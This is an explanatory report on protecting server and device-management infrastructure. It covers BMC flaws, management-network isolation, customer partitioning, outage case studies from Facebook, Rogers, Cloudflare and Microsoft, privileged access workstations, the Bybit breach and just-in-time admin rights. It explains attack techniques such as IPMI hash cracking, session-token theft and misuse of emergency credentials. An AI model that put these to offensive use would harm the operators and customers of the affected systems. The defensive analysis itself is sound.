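A BMC, the management computer on a server's motherboard, starts before the rest of the server and keeps running after the server shuts down. Only cutting the mains power stops it, according to the slides for *Lights Out* (2026), a Black Hat talk by HD Moore, co-founder of the network-scanning company runZero. If a bad update leaves a thousand servers unable to start, engineers can use the BMCs to see each server's screen, attach a repair disk over the network and reinstall the operating system without visiting the building.

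An attacker can use the same functions to boot a server from a malicious disk, bypassing the installed system's login and security software. Reinstalling the operating system or replacing the server's disks does not remove an intruder from the BMC, because the controller stores its software on a separate chip. In 2021 researchers found iLOBleed, malware that ran on Hewlett Packard Enterprise's BMCs. It could wipe a server's disks on command, and it faked firmware upgrades to stay in place. In June 2025 CISA added a BMC flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities for the first time, according to runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*.

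Some BMCs end up on the wrong network by accident. Network World reports that many servers have one network port that the BMC shares with the server. If the BMC's settings reset, it may request an address on whatever network the cable connects to. The company's diagram may show a separate management network while the BMC is on the server's network, behind access rules written only for the server.

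The Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), the most common protocol for reaching baseboard management controllers (BMCs), has a design flaw that researchers published in 2013. Before anyone logs in, a BMC will send out a hash, a value computed from an account's password. An attacker can test password guesses against the hash on another computer, where the BMC can't count failed logins or raise an alarm.

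Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet, of which 24,650 gave out password hashes. The researchers judged that attackers could recover about a third of the passwords using public word lists or predictable factory formats. Factory passwords that are unique to each machine can still be cracked. Supermicro, a large manufacturer, uses ten random capital letters, and eight graphics processors could try all 26<sup>10</sup> (about 141 trillion) combinations in roughly an hour.

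### The DEF CON research

In August 2026 Moore presented a broader study of BMCs and similar devices at Black Hat and at DEF CON, another security conference. He collected 282 versions of device firmware from 40 manufacturers, unpacked them and used several AI models to look for flaws in the code. He then tried to refute each suspected flaw and tested the remaining ones in emulators and on physical servers. He confirmed 123 vulnerabilities and drafted 35 advisories to eight manufacturers.

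Moore rated 23 of those 123 vulnerabilities critical or high, and most require the attacker to already have a valid login. The most serious findings were four sequences of flaws, in three manufacturers' software, that let an attacker without a login gain administrator rights.

Moore estimated how many devices were at risk by scanning the internet for IPMI and adding results from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. About 51,000 internet-facing devices responded, though another of his slides lists 40,634. Network World reported that some of the vulnerable devices controlled servers with a million dollars' worth of graphics processors, behind a web login with no password. For internal networks, Moore used an anonymised sample of about 130,000 devices from runZero's customers.

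According to Moore's DEF CON slides, also titled *Lights Out*, an attacker could easily take over 12% of devices on internal networks before the new findings and 30% after them. Network World rounds the 30% to one in three. On the internet, the share rose from 8% to 21%. These figures include devices with default or weak passwords, but they would be higher if they included every device that gives out a hash.

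The Black Hat slides give lower starting figures, 8% on internal networks and 2% on the internet, apparently because they include only attacks that need no password. Their final figures, 29% and 23%, are close to the DEF CON ones. The percentages rose because Moore found flaws that were already in the devices, which attackers may or may not have known about.

The gap between internal networks and the internet is probably smaller than these percentages suggest. About 22% of the internet devices were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers. Moore left them in the total but did not test them. Removing them raises the final Black Hat figure for the internet from 23% to about 29%, the same as on internal networks. Internal devices were still much more likely to give out a password hash: 47% did, compared with about 24% of internet devices after the same correction.

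The internal sample comes from customers of runZero, which sells products that find such devices, so it may not represent companies in general. The internet results have some outside support, because Lava's count of BMCs that gave out hashes, 24,650, is close to Moore's 23,288, although both teams relied partly on Shodan.

Isolation remains the main defence while owners wait for manufacturers to fix the flaws. runZero published details of the flaws in OpenBMC, open-source software that several manufacturers build into their products, on 15 September 2026 (todb, 2026, *Lights Out*). For devices without a fix, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* recommends a dedicated management network or a VPN.

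Small add-on devices that let someone control a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse over the network create a similar risk. The Hacker News reports that in 2026 the security company Eclypsium found nine flaws in four low-cost models, and that the worst let an attacker take control of the device without logging in. One manufacturer had not fixed either of the two flaws in its product.

### Intruders on the authorised path

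Isolation greatly reduces the number of computers from which an attack can start. Suppose the hypothetical supplier with 50 administrators has 1,000 employees in all, and each employee's laptop has an independent 1% risk of compromise per year. If every laptop can reach the management console, an attacker will almost certainly control at least one of them during the year. If only the administrators' laptops can reach it, the chance that an attacker controls one of those falls to about 39%.

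Isolation can't remove that remaining 39%, because administrators need their access to do their jobs. A jump host passes on commands from a stolen session just as it does from a genuine one. But it also gives the company one place to record commands and cut off access, which is of some use even against an intruder on the authorised path. The Viasat intruder spent hours moving between management systems before disabling the modems. An alarm on that route could have helped, but only if somebody had recognised the activity as hostile and stopped it in time.

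BMCs also create a way into the management network from the servers it manages. Moore explains that on many servers, anyone with full control of the operating system can command the BMC through an internal connection without a BMC password. This traffic doesn't cross the management network, so a firewall there cannot filter it. But the BMC is usually attached to that network, so an attacker who controls the BMC can try to break into the BMCs of other servers.

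This is a particular problem for hosting companies that rent out whole servers, because their customers have full control of the operating system. Moore says such companies already disable the internal connection. He also recommends giving each BMC its own VLAN where the network allows it, so that an intruder who takes over one has no direct route to the others.

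## How are management functions separated from the service, and what happens when one fails?

Some of a supplier's own software has to reach the management plane, however well the supplier isolates its management network. For example, a customer who has lost a laptop may log in to a web portal and ask the supplier to wipe it, so the portal must be able to pass on the request. An attacker who breaks into the portal can try to use the same route. Suppliers can make this harder by separating the software that serves customers from the software that commands devices. How they separate the two also affects whether devices keep working when management fails, and whether engineers still have access when the service fails.

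### Separate code, accounts, databases and credentials

Suppose the supplier's portal and management console share one database, which holds a list of pending commands that devices check every minute. If a flaw in the portal's search box lets an attacker write to the database, the attacker can add 40,000 wipe commands to the list without logging in as an administrator. JumpCloud's attackers similarly inserted instructions into the data behind its commands framework.

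With functional separation, the portal has its own database, which holds only a copy of each device's status. A separate management service keeps the command list and signs each command with a secret key, and devices reject any command without a valid signature. The two programs share as little code as possible and run under different accounts, so control of one gives no rights over the other. The portal can only send the management service a short request naming a customer, a device and an action. Before signing, the service checks that the customer has logged in and owns the device.

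An attacker in the portal can no longer sign commands, but may still be able to send requests on behalf of customers who are logged in. The management service therefore needs its own limit on how many devices one customer can wipe in an hour. It also needs to get proof of login from somewhere other than the portal, because otherwise the attacker could fake logins for all 400 customers.

Separating management functions from the service fails when one credential works on both sides. Attackers exploited such credentials at BeyondTrust, where one stolen key worked on two AWS accounts, and at Verkada, whose support server held administrator logins.

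AWS divides most of its services along similar lines. Its *Control planes and data planes* uses "control plane" in the usual cloud sense, to mean the functions that create, inspect, change and delete customers' resources. Starting a rented server is a control-plane action, while the running server belongs to the data plane. AWS says it separates the two for performance and availability, because data planes are simpler and so fail less often. This shows that a very large supplier can work this way, but not how well the separation withstands an attacker.

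### Dividing customers into groups

A supplier can also partition its customers, giving each group its own management credentials. If the hypothetical supplier divides its 40,000 devices into 20 equal groups, each has 2,000 devices belonging to 20 customers. An attacker who steals one group's credential can wipe those 2,000 devices in 20 seconds, at 100 commands a second, but can't reach the other 38,000. The 50 administrators would need 1,000 working hours in total for repairs, which would take them half a week instead of ten weeks.

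This works only if administrators' access follows the same boundaries. If every administrator holds all 20 credentials, one compromised laptop still exposes all 40,000 devices. If each administrator manages two groups, every group has five administrators and one compromised laptop exposes 4,000 devices. Compromising a role that spans all the groups, such as one for a script that counts devices every night, again exposes all 40,000 if the role can also issue commands.

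Partitions offer less protection when every group's software has the same flaw. The Kaseya customers who ran their own servers were already separate from one another, but the attackers used the same flaws against dozens of them. Viasat said the damage from the attack on its network stayed within a single consumer-oriented partition.

Groups also need their own copies of the services they rely on. AWS divides each region into Availability Zones, which are physically separate sites with their own power. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes a case where automatic checks miss a fault in one of three zones. A request that passes through two services, each spread over all three zones, has a 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 chance of avoiding the faulty zone. With *N* such services, the chance falls to (2/3)<sup>*N*</sup>. If every service calls only the copy in its own zone, the chance stays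 at 2/3.

The supplier can use the same boundaries to slow down changes. AWS installs new EC2 software in different zones on different days, so that a bad release affects only one zone before engineers withdraw it. Cloudflare used to send configuration changes to its whole network within seconds, and two faulty changes caused outages in November and December 2025. Cloudflare reported in 2026 that it now releases most such changes in stages and automatically reverses them if monitoring detects a problem.

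Staged release could also limit an attack. If the hypothetical supplier's console had to wait an hour between groups, wiping all 40,000 devices would take about 19 hours instead of seven minutes, and staff would have an hour to react after the first 2,000 stopped responding. This works only if the attacker cannot switch off the delay from the same console.

But delays also slow urgent repairs. At Microsoft, one urgent fix took five or six days to reach every system worldwide, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. The executive who disclosed this wants urgent security fixes safely deployed worldwide within an hour of detection.

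Partitions can fail even without an attacker. On 12 November 2026 a software defect began to disable the gateway servers that carry traffic to Microsoft's email service. The failure spread past barriers meant to keep it within one group of servers. Traffic moved from failed servers to healthy ones and overloaded them, until the fault had affected more than 80% of the servers, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The email service was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* reports that Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and separate gateway capacity for them.

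### Keeping the service running without management

AWS's *Static stability* describes a principle for keeping a service running when its management functions stop working. A statically stable service continues in its last good state when something it depends on fails, without anyone having to change anything, though it may miss new instructions.

EC2, which rents out virtual servers, is AWS's main example. Each physical machine stores all the information it needs to direct its customers' traffic. If the control plane fails, the machine may not receive updates about new servers or firewall rules, but existing traffic still flows. A virtual server can even restart without contacting the control plane.

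The spare capacity costs money because it has to be running before anything fails. If any two of three zones must be able to carry the full load, each needs enough capacity for half of it, so the company pays for 50% more than it normally uses. AWS considers this safer than starting new servers during an emergency, which would make recovery depend on the control plane when it is most likely to malfunction.

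Static stability makes it easier for a supplier under attack to switch off the management plane. Mobile Guardian shut down its servers to contain the wiping of pupils' iPads. If devices keep working without the console, a supplier can do this early, on suspicion alone, with little disruption to customers. Static stability helps less where remote management is itself the product. When Kaseya told customers to switch off their servers, many service providers lost their main tool for days.

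A device that keeps its last settings will also keep any hostile ones, and it won't receive notice that the supplier has since cancelled a stolen password. AWS's *Appendix A* lists changing passwords and attaching new access policies among its control-plane actions, so a customer may be unable to shut out an intruder while that control plane is down.

Engineers also have to decide what a system should do when it has no good state to fall back on. Cloudflare's software now rejects a configuration file it can't read and uses the previous one. If there is no previous one, some products "fail open", letting traffic through with reduced checks, and others "fail close", blocking it. Failing open suits a filter for automated web traffic, because blocking all traffic would take customers' websites offline. It would be dangerous for a device's check on wipe commands, because an attacker could bypass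 the check by making it fail.

AWS puts at least one emergency control in the data plane for reliability. Customers can use it to redirect an application's traffic away from a failed site, and AWS recommends operating it by sending typed commands to the highly available data plane.

### Facebook, October 2021

A circular dependency exists when a system needs the thing it is supposed to repair. AWS tries to eliminate these dependencies because they can prevent a service from recovering. Facebook had several such dependencies in 2021.

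On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, Facebook staff issued a command to assess capacity on the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. The command disconnected all the data centres. An automated audit tool should have blocked it but had a bug, according to the post-mortem Facebook (2021) published the next day.

Facebook's name servers then made the outage worse. Engineers had set each one to stop announcing itself to the internet if it lost contact with the data centres, since this normally meant that its own connection was faulty. This time they all lost contact at once, so they all stopped announcing themselves. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them to look up Facebook's addresses.

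Engineers couldn't reach the data centres in the normal way because the network was down, and many of their diagnostic tools needed the missing name servers. The out-of-band network was also down, and Facebook doesn't explain why.

Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where its own security measures delayed them. The buildings are hard to enter, and Facebook had chosen equipment that is difficult to modify even with physical access. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, cites news reports that engineers could not get into the facilities at all, but Facebook says only that arranging secure access took extra time.

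Once the backbone was working, engineers restored services gradually. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers had practised this in "storm" drills, in which Facebook deliberately takes a service, data centre or whole region offline. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a conference talk by an engineer at Meta, Facebook's parent company.

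Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That tradeoff is reasonable for a social network but harder to defend for a service people need in an emergency.

### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers is one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, during a network upgrade, its staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information some of its routers passed to the core of the network. The excess routing information crashed the core routers within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, and many could not call emergency services.

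Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review commissioned by the Canadian telecoms regulator (CRTC), found that Rogers had first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk. Because the early phases went well, the company's risk formula downgraded the sixth phase to low risk, so staff could make the change without laboratory tests or senior approval. The core routers also had no limit on how much routing information they would accept.

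Rogers's management network ran over the same core as its service. When the core failed, remote staff lost access to the equipment they had to repair, and the network operations centre had no backup connection from another carrier. Employees' phones used the Rogers network too. Staff reached the operations centre about two hours into the outage, but Rogers took nearly five hours to start sending other companies' SIM cards to its remote sites.

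Engineers needed about 14 hours of the 26-hour outage to find the cause. At first they had no error logs from the failed routers and didn't know which of that night's several changes to reverse. They also first focused on the core routers that had crashed rather than the ones that had flooded them. Xona Partners doesn't estimate how much time a working management network would have saved.

Rogers had divided its network into regions, but Xona Partners found that the nature of the failure limited the benefit. Since the outage, Rogers has built a separate management network and connected its operations centre and other critical sites through other carriers. The CRTC noted in its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) that Rogers had confirmed carrying out all the recommended measures.

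Rogers' new network helps with recovery, and Xona Partners expects it to improve security too, because ordinary users can't normally reach it. Facebook's physical security, in contrast, had slowed its repairs.

### Cloudflare and Microsoft, 2025 and 2026

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 lasted about two hours and ten minutes. The company's security systems kept staff from the tools they needed, and some internal systems failed along with the network, according to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025). Cloudflare protects its own infrastructure with the products it sells, so a fault in those products can also shut out the engineers who repair them.

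Customers had a similar problem because Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile, a Cloudflare product that was down, to check that visitors are human. Customers who were not already logged in and had no API token could not change their settings. Cloudflare had five months' warning of this dependency, because a Turnstile failure had also blocked password logins in June 2025. It reported that its API kept working during that earlier outage.

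Access controls often contribute to outages. In *Omnipresent availability risks in cloud software*, a blog post based on companies' incident reports, Hochstein (2026) writes that most major cloud incidents involve overload, security controls that deny valid access, or networking problems. He thinks these risks are unavoidable.

Microsoft's outage in November 2026 was milder, with no reports that engineers could not reach the servers. But they coordinated the repair over Teams, Microsoft's own chat service, which the outage had also affected. IBTimes UK reports that they exchanged more than 11,000 messages across 11 chats and that an executive described the response as a "fog of war".

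*Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) lists Intune, the device-management service that attackers probably used against Stryker, among the services that failed. A customer under attack that day might have been unable to use Intune to lock a stolen device.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access is emergency access for when the normal way in has failed. At Cloudflare, it lets certain employees raise their own privileges during a serious incident. Before the 2025 outages, only a handful of people had it, and it covered few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 important services.

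Cloudflare tested these first with small teams and then, on 7 April 2026, in a drill with more than 200 people. A drill helps only if it includes the right failure. Rogers held drills before its outage, but they did not reveal that staff lacked spare phones or that the operations centre lacked a backup connection. Facebook had never rehearsed the loss of its whole backbone. Meta (2026) announced storm drills for a data centre that loses power without warning.

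The hypothetical supplier could test its emergency access by turning off its normal login service and office phones for an afternoon. An on-call engineer would have to restore a group of test devices using only the emergency credentials and written instructions. This would expose an expired password or a hidden dependency on the login service.

None of these four outages involved an attacker, and the companies wrote little about how one might exploit emergency access. But emergency credentials have to work when the login server and the approval system are down, so they bypass checks that would normally stop a thief, and they usually carry broad powers. An attacker who has already infected an engineer's laptop could cause an outage and wait for the engineer to type in the emergency password.

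Giving more administrators break-glass access makes recovery faster, but it also makes that access more likely to be stolen. If all 50 of the supplier's administrators can use it from their laptops, an attacker has ten times as many laptops to try as they would if only five could.

The supplier can reduce the risk by storing the emergency credentials offline, requiring two people to retrieve them and replacing them after each use. Because genuine use is rare, every use can set off an alarm, provided the alarm doesn't depend on the systems that have failed. Each of the 20 customer groups also needs its own credential, because a shared one would create another global role, and anyone who stole it could reach all 40,000 devices.

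## How are administrators' computers protected?

Any administrative login, including an emergency password, is only as safe as the computer on which an engineer types it. Some suppliers therefore give administrators a second, locked-down computer, called a privileged access workstation (PAW), for administrative work only.

### The clean source principle

Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* defines the clean source principle as requiring "all security dependencies to be as trustworthy as the object being secured". A security dependency is anything that controls the object, directly or indirectly. Petri, an IT publication, gives the example of a domain controller, the server that checks logins across a company's Windows network. Its dependencies include its administrators' accounts and workstations.

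A system may depend on a more trusted system, but not on a less trusted one. For example, an office laptop can safely take its settings from the domain controller, but a domain controller that takes commands from an office laptop is only as secure as the laptop.

To apply the principle, a supplier has to trace control backwards from its customers' devices. At the hypothetical supplier, the console controls 40,000 devices, 50 accounts control the console, and 50 laptops control the accounts. If the office device-management service can install software on those laptops, whoever runs that service can also reach the console. So can a helpdesk employee who can reset an administrator's password. The trace also has to include servers that hold administrator credentials, as one did at Verkada.

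SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) says that companies constantly violate the principle. SpecterOps sells software for finding such violations, so it has an interest in the claim. However, the JumpCloud attack, which began with a phishing message to one engineer, fits the pattern.

### Why multi-factor login is not enough

Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires proof of identity besides a password. The strongest kind, phishing-resistant MFA, uses a cryptographic key that works only with the genuine website, so an administrator can't give it away on a fake login page.

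MFA protects the login. Afterwards the server issues a session token, a string of characters that the administrator's browser sends with every later request. The server treats anyone who sends the token as the administrator and does not ask for the second proof again until the session expires. Malware on the administrator's computer can copy the token and send it to an attacker. Microsoft's *September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists token theft among the techniques attackers use to get into networks.

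A supplier can tie the token to a key stored in a chip inside the computer, so that a copy won't work on another computer. But an attacker who controls the computer can send commands from it directly, and the chip will respond as usual. Shorter sessions don't help much against mass disablement either, because the hypothetical supplier's console can wipe all 40,000 devices in under seven minutes, well within even a 15-minute session.

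### Safe{Wallet}, February 2025

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. They got in through a computer at Safe, the company behind Safe{Wallet}, which Bybit used to approve transfers. Safe{Wallet} is a service for cryptocurrency accounts that require several people to sign each transaction.

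On 4 February a Safe developer downloaded a software project onto a Mac, probably because the attackers had tricked them into it. Its name suggested a stock-investment simulator. Safe, which had hired Mandiant to investigate, described the developer as "one of the very few personnel that had higher access", according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

Safe kept its systems in an AWS account that required a new MFA check every 12 hours. The attackers tried and failed to register their own MFA device, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. They then used malware on a developer's computer to steal the tokens of open sessions, and worked inside the AWS account while those sessions lasted.

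From there they could add malicious code to the files behind Safe's service, as The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* explains. Bybit's staff then approved what looked like a routine transfer. Several people had to sign, but they all relied on Safe's service, whose security depended on the AWS account and, in turn, on one developer's computer.

The case also weakens the argument for having few administrators, which relies on a calculation that assumes attackers hit laptops at random. Attackers who want a particular supplier can look for the few people with the most access. Having fewer administrators still helps, but probably less than calculated.

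Safe's account is preliminary, and some of it may never become clearer because the attackers deleted their malware and the command history from the developer's computer, according to heise online's *Billion-dollar coup*. Safe's first statement gave so little detail about the break-in that Changpeng Zhao, the former head of the rival exchange Binance, publicly complained of its "vague language". The FBI blames a group called TraderTraitor, which has links to the North Korean state.

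### What a privileged access workstation allows

Administrators who have a privileged access workstation (PAW) use another machine for email and general browsing. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* advises companies to block PAWs from the internet altogether. That suits a supplier whose management systems are all on its own network. An administrator of a cloud console needs some web access, and Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* distinguishes visits to a few well-known administrative sites from general browsing. The PAW can then allow those sites and block the rest.

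A privileged access workstation (PAW) runs only programs on an approved list, and its user can't add to the list because they have no administrator rights on the machine. Safe's developer could not have run the fake simulator on a PAW. But developers often have to run unfamiliar code, so they would need a second machine for that work, with no access to the live AWS account.

Several protections depend on the hardware. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a chip that stores cryptographic keys and uses them without releasing them. Secure Boot checks the start-up software's signature every time the machine starts, which makes it much harder for malware to load before the operating system. Disk encryption protects against someone who takes the machine and tries to alter its files. Microsoft also recommends Credential Guard, a Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets from other programs,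 which helps prevent pass-the-hash attacks.

The management system should accept logins only from privileged access workstations (PAWs). Otherwise, a thief can use a stolen password from any computer, and administrators may log in from ordinary laptops. The console can check for a certificate whose private key is stored in the PAW's TPM. If the PAWs have their own network, the console can also check that the connection comes from it. The Saudi National Cybersecurity Authority's *Standard Privileged Access Workstation Template* requires a logically and physically dedicated network segment for PAWs.

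Administrators need separate accounts as well as separate computers. Microsoft says from its own experience that an attacker who compromises a single identity used everywhere may be able to get into every part of the company. If an administrator uses the same account to open the console and to read email on an ordinary laptop, an attacker on the laptop can try to use that account.

The clean source principle applies to the PAW too. Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* calls for controlled purchasing to prevent tampering before the machines arrive. The service that configures the PAWs needs as much protection as the PAWs themselves. If a company manages PAWs and office laptops through one service, an attacker with broad rights over that service could install malware on both.

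### Jump hosts and virtual machines

A jump host doesn't replace a privileged access workstation (PAW), because it can't distinguish an attacker's commands from the administrator's. If an administrator connects to the jump host from an infected office laptop, the attacker can watch the screen, record the keystrokes and type into the open session.

NICC's *Why PAW* (2022), slides from the UK telecoms standards body, identifies four places where an attacker can break into privileged access: the account, the device, the intermediary and the interface. A jump host is an intermediary, so securing it alone does not protect the device. The machine on which somebody types a command has power over everything the command reaches, which is why the slides pair "clean source" with "clean keyboard". The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends using hardened workstations and jump hosts together.

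Administrators who don't want to carry two computers can replace one with a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs as a program on a real one. The real computer, called the host, controls the virtual machine's memory, screen and keyboard, so malware on the host can spy on the virtual machine without exploiting any flaw. Malware inside the virtual machine needs a flaw in the virtualisation software, or a careless setting such as a shared folder, to reach the host. The PAW should therefore be the host, with the ordinary desktop in the virtual machine. LaughterSec's *Privileged Administrative Workstations (PAWs)*, a set of personal notes on security, lists this arrangement as an alternative to separate hardware.

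| Arrangement | What an attacker can do after infecting the machine used for email |
|---|---|
| Office laptop connects straight to the console | Steal the session or send commands from the laptop |
| Office laptop connects through a jump host | Send commands through the open session, though the jump host may record them |
| Administrative virtual machine runs on the office laptop | Watch and control the virtual machine |
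| Office virtual machine runs on the PAW | Reach the console only by breaking out of the virtual machine |
| Separate office laptop and PAW | Reach the console only by some other route, such as a file the administrator copies across |

Where physical PAWs cost too much, Microsoft's guidance departs from this order and suggests hosted ones, which are virtual desktops in a tightly controlled part of Microsoft's cloud. An administrator who opens a hosted PAW from an office laptop is in much the same position as one who uses a jump host. The console's session token stays on the hosted desktop, where malware on the laptop can't simply copy it, but an attacker who controls the laptop can still take over the session while the administrator is connected.

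### Microsoft's model and government guidance

Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* treats the privileged access workstation (PAW) as one part of a "closed loop" that admits only trustworthy devices, accounts and intermediaries. It warns that no single product will solve the problem. It also warns against "expense in depth", meaning adding more of the same familiar controls, often firewalls, after they have stopped being useful. Microsoft sells many of the products it recommends, although its reasoning does not depend on them.

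The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced its own PAW principles on 24 March 2025, according to Cyber Tzar's *Privileged access workstations* (2025), an entry on a news-aggregation site. The UK government's telecoms code concentrates on the administrator's computer and bans "browse up", while Microsoft's closed loop covers the whole path from the keyboard to the managed system. A telecoms company could follow both, but the ban is hard to reconcile with a hosted PAW that an administrator opens from the laptop they use for email.

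### How far Microsoft has gone itself

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, in November 2023, after state-sponsored attackers exploited weaknesses at Microsoft to compromise US government data. The company's published progress reports on the programme contain only its own figures.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), the July announcement of its latest report, says phishing-resistant MFA protects 99.97% of user-device combinations, compared with 99.6% in November 2025. If Microsoft counted the same way both times, the unprotected share fell from one in 250 to about one in 3,300. These figures measure login protection, though, and the Safe attackers bypassed a login check by stealing open sessions. The announcement doesn't say how many computers are locked down.

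A summary of Microsoft's November 2025 report says that all access to the company's production systems, which run live services, required locked-down devices. Microsoft was also deploying more of these devices. In September 2024 it reported more than 15,000 new ones in three months. Its November 2024 update put the total at almost 100,000 and said that 28,000 high-risk users had been moved to secure virtual machines, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative*. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025) gives a similar total of 98,000 for April 2025.

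The number of devices seems to have changed little between November 2024 and April 2025. The rise from 15,000 in September 2024 to almost 100,000 in November is probably not real growth, because the September figure covers only new devices and the later ones look like totals.

Microsoft had more than 100,000 engineers, product managers and designers in 2024, so it has evidently given locked-down computers to far more than a small group of administrators. The reports show that a very large supplier can distribute such machines, but they don't include an estimate of how many break-ins the machines have prevented. They also omit how many people can reach production, how many exceptions Microsoft allows, and whether each "locked-down" device meets Microsoft's standard for a privileged access workstation (PAW).

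### Costs and workarounds

The hypothetical supplier could afford 50 privileged access workstations, which would cost $100,000 at an assumed $2,000 each. The 20,000 hours of repairs after a mass wipe would cost $1 million at $50 an hour, before any compensation to customers. If the workstations cut the yearly risk of compromise from 1% to 0.1% per machine, the chance that an attacker controls at least one administrator's computer in a given year would fall from 39% to about 5%. The tenfold reduction is also an assumption, and a determined attacker may succeed more often.

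The inconvenience to staff may matter more than the price. Microsoft reported in September 2024 that developers and operators tend to "work-around" security requirements that conflict with their individual productivity. With a PAW, they could carry files across on a memory stick, ask for more and more websites on the approved list, or leave one console open to ordinary laptops because an old tool doesn't run on the new machines, and each of these reopens a path that the PAW was supposed to close.

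Microsoft makes the secure way of working the easier one by providing ready-made tools and templates, which it calls "paved paths". It had to remove several classes of tools and business processes before it could enforce stricter device rules for more than 75,000 users. A smaller supplier should expect some of the same work, and should test its repair tools on a privileged access workstation before it blocks access from other computers.

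In an emergency, an administrator without a privileged access workstation (PAW) at hand can't act until they reach one. If that takes 40 minutes, an attacker could wipe every device well before then. The supplier can require whoever is on call to carry a PAW, and keep spares at the operations centre. It also has to plan for a failure of the service that verifies PAWs, because a console that accepts only PAWs would then lock everyone out. A few PAWs with offline credentials could provide emergency access if staff use them in drills and keep their software up to date.

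## How are permanent administrative rights removed?

A privileged access workstation makes an administrator's session harder to steal, but a thief who does steal it can use whatever rights the account holds at the time. TrustedSec warns in *The Privileged Roles Nobody Talks About* that an account with a permanent role is privileged "24/7", and so is a session token stolen from it. Suppliers can replace permanent rights with just-in-time rights, which administrators request for a task and lose automatically afterwards.

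### A just-in-time grant, step by step

Microsoft's Privileged Identity Management (PIM) handles requests for administrative roles in Entra ID, the company's service for logins and permissions. A manager first makes an administrator eligible for a role, which lets the administrator request the role but not use it yet. Eligibility can be permanent or have start and end dates.

An administrator with work to do picks the role from a list, types a reason and chooses how long to hold the role, up to a maximum the company sets. Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise, advises someone with a 90-minute job to ask for two hours. Someone who can't start until 3 p.m. can schedule the role to activate then.

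PIM can then require the administrator, who has already logged in, to prove their identity again. This should stop a thief who has only a copied session token, provided the system doesn't accept the earlier login as proof. The company can also require a colleague to approve the request. PIM can notify other staff once the role is active, and it withdraws the role when the time runs out.

Many of these steps are optional, and companies can configure them separately for each role, so a company can use PIM and still grant its most powerful role without anyone's approval. Compass Security's series *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) lists weak PIM settings among the common problems.

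Expiry also doesn't undo what somebody did while the role was active. An attacker with one hour of access can create a new administrator account or schedule a job to run later. At JumpCloud, a job started four days after staff had revoked the stolen access. So the supplier has to check what changed during each activation, especially new accounts and scheduled jobs.

### Limiting time and limiting scope

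The hypothetical supplier's 50 administrators have standing rights around the clock, for a total of 50 × 168 = 8,400 privileged hours a week. If each instead activates those rights twice a week for an hour each time, the total falls to 100 hours, a reduction of about 99%.

But an administrator can still wipe all 40,000 devices during any of those 100 hours. To reduce the damage from a single stolen session, the supplier has to limit which devices the administrator can reach and what they can do to them. If each activation covers only one of the supplier's 20 customer groups, a stolen session exposes 2,000 devices. Multiplying privileged hours by the number of devices within reach shows the combined effect of limiting both hours and devices.

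| Arrangement | Privileged hours a week | Most devices one account can reach | Device-hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rights | 8,400 | 40,000 | 336 million |
| Just-in-time rights over everything | 100 | 40,000 | 4 million |
| Just-in-time rights over one group | 100 | 2,000 | 200,000 |
| The same, plus one script with standing rights over everything | 268 | 40,000 | 6.9 million |

In Intune, a company can label devices with "scope tags", for example by region or business unit, and restrict an administrator to devices with a particular tag. Microsoft (2026) advises companies to also limit which actions an administrator can take, and not to use its broadest roles for daily work. Health-ISAC's *Configuring Microsoft Intune Tenant Administration to Safeguard Devices from Unwanted Wipes*, guidance for healthcare organisations, recommends removing the bulk-wipe permission from everyday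 roles.

### Machine accounts and API keys

Programs need administrative access too. A script that counts devices every night can't approve a login prompt on a phone, so it often has an API key that works all the time. The API key stolen from BeyondTrust, for example, could reset passwords. In the table's last row, one script has privileged access for 168 hours a week, more than all 50 administrators combined.

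Because these accounts run unattended, it is usually easier to limit what they can do than how long they have access. The counting script only has to read the device list, so it doesn't need permission to wipe devices. Microsoft (2025) reports narrowing permissions in this way for its own Microsoft 365 applications. An application that needs data from a few SharePoint document sites now gets access to only those sites rather than to all of them. Microsoft also monitors its applications for excessive access.

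A script that must change devices could get a short-lived key from a separate service each time it runs. An attacker who controlled that service or the job schedule could also obtain keys, so both would need the same protection as the console. TrustedSec's *Hardening Intune* lists reviewing the programs registered to use Microsoft's API among the first day's tasks, along with removing standing rights.

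### What the exposure sum leaves out

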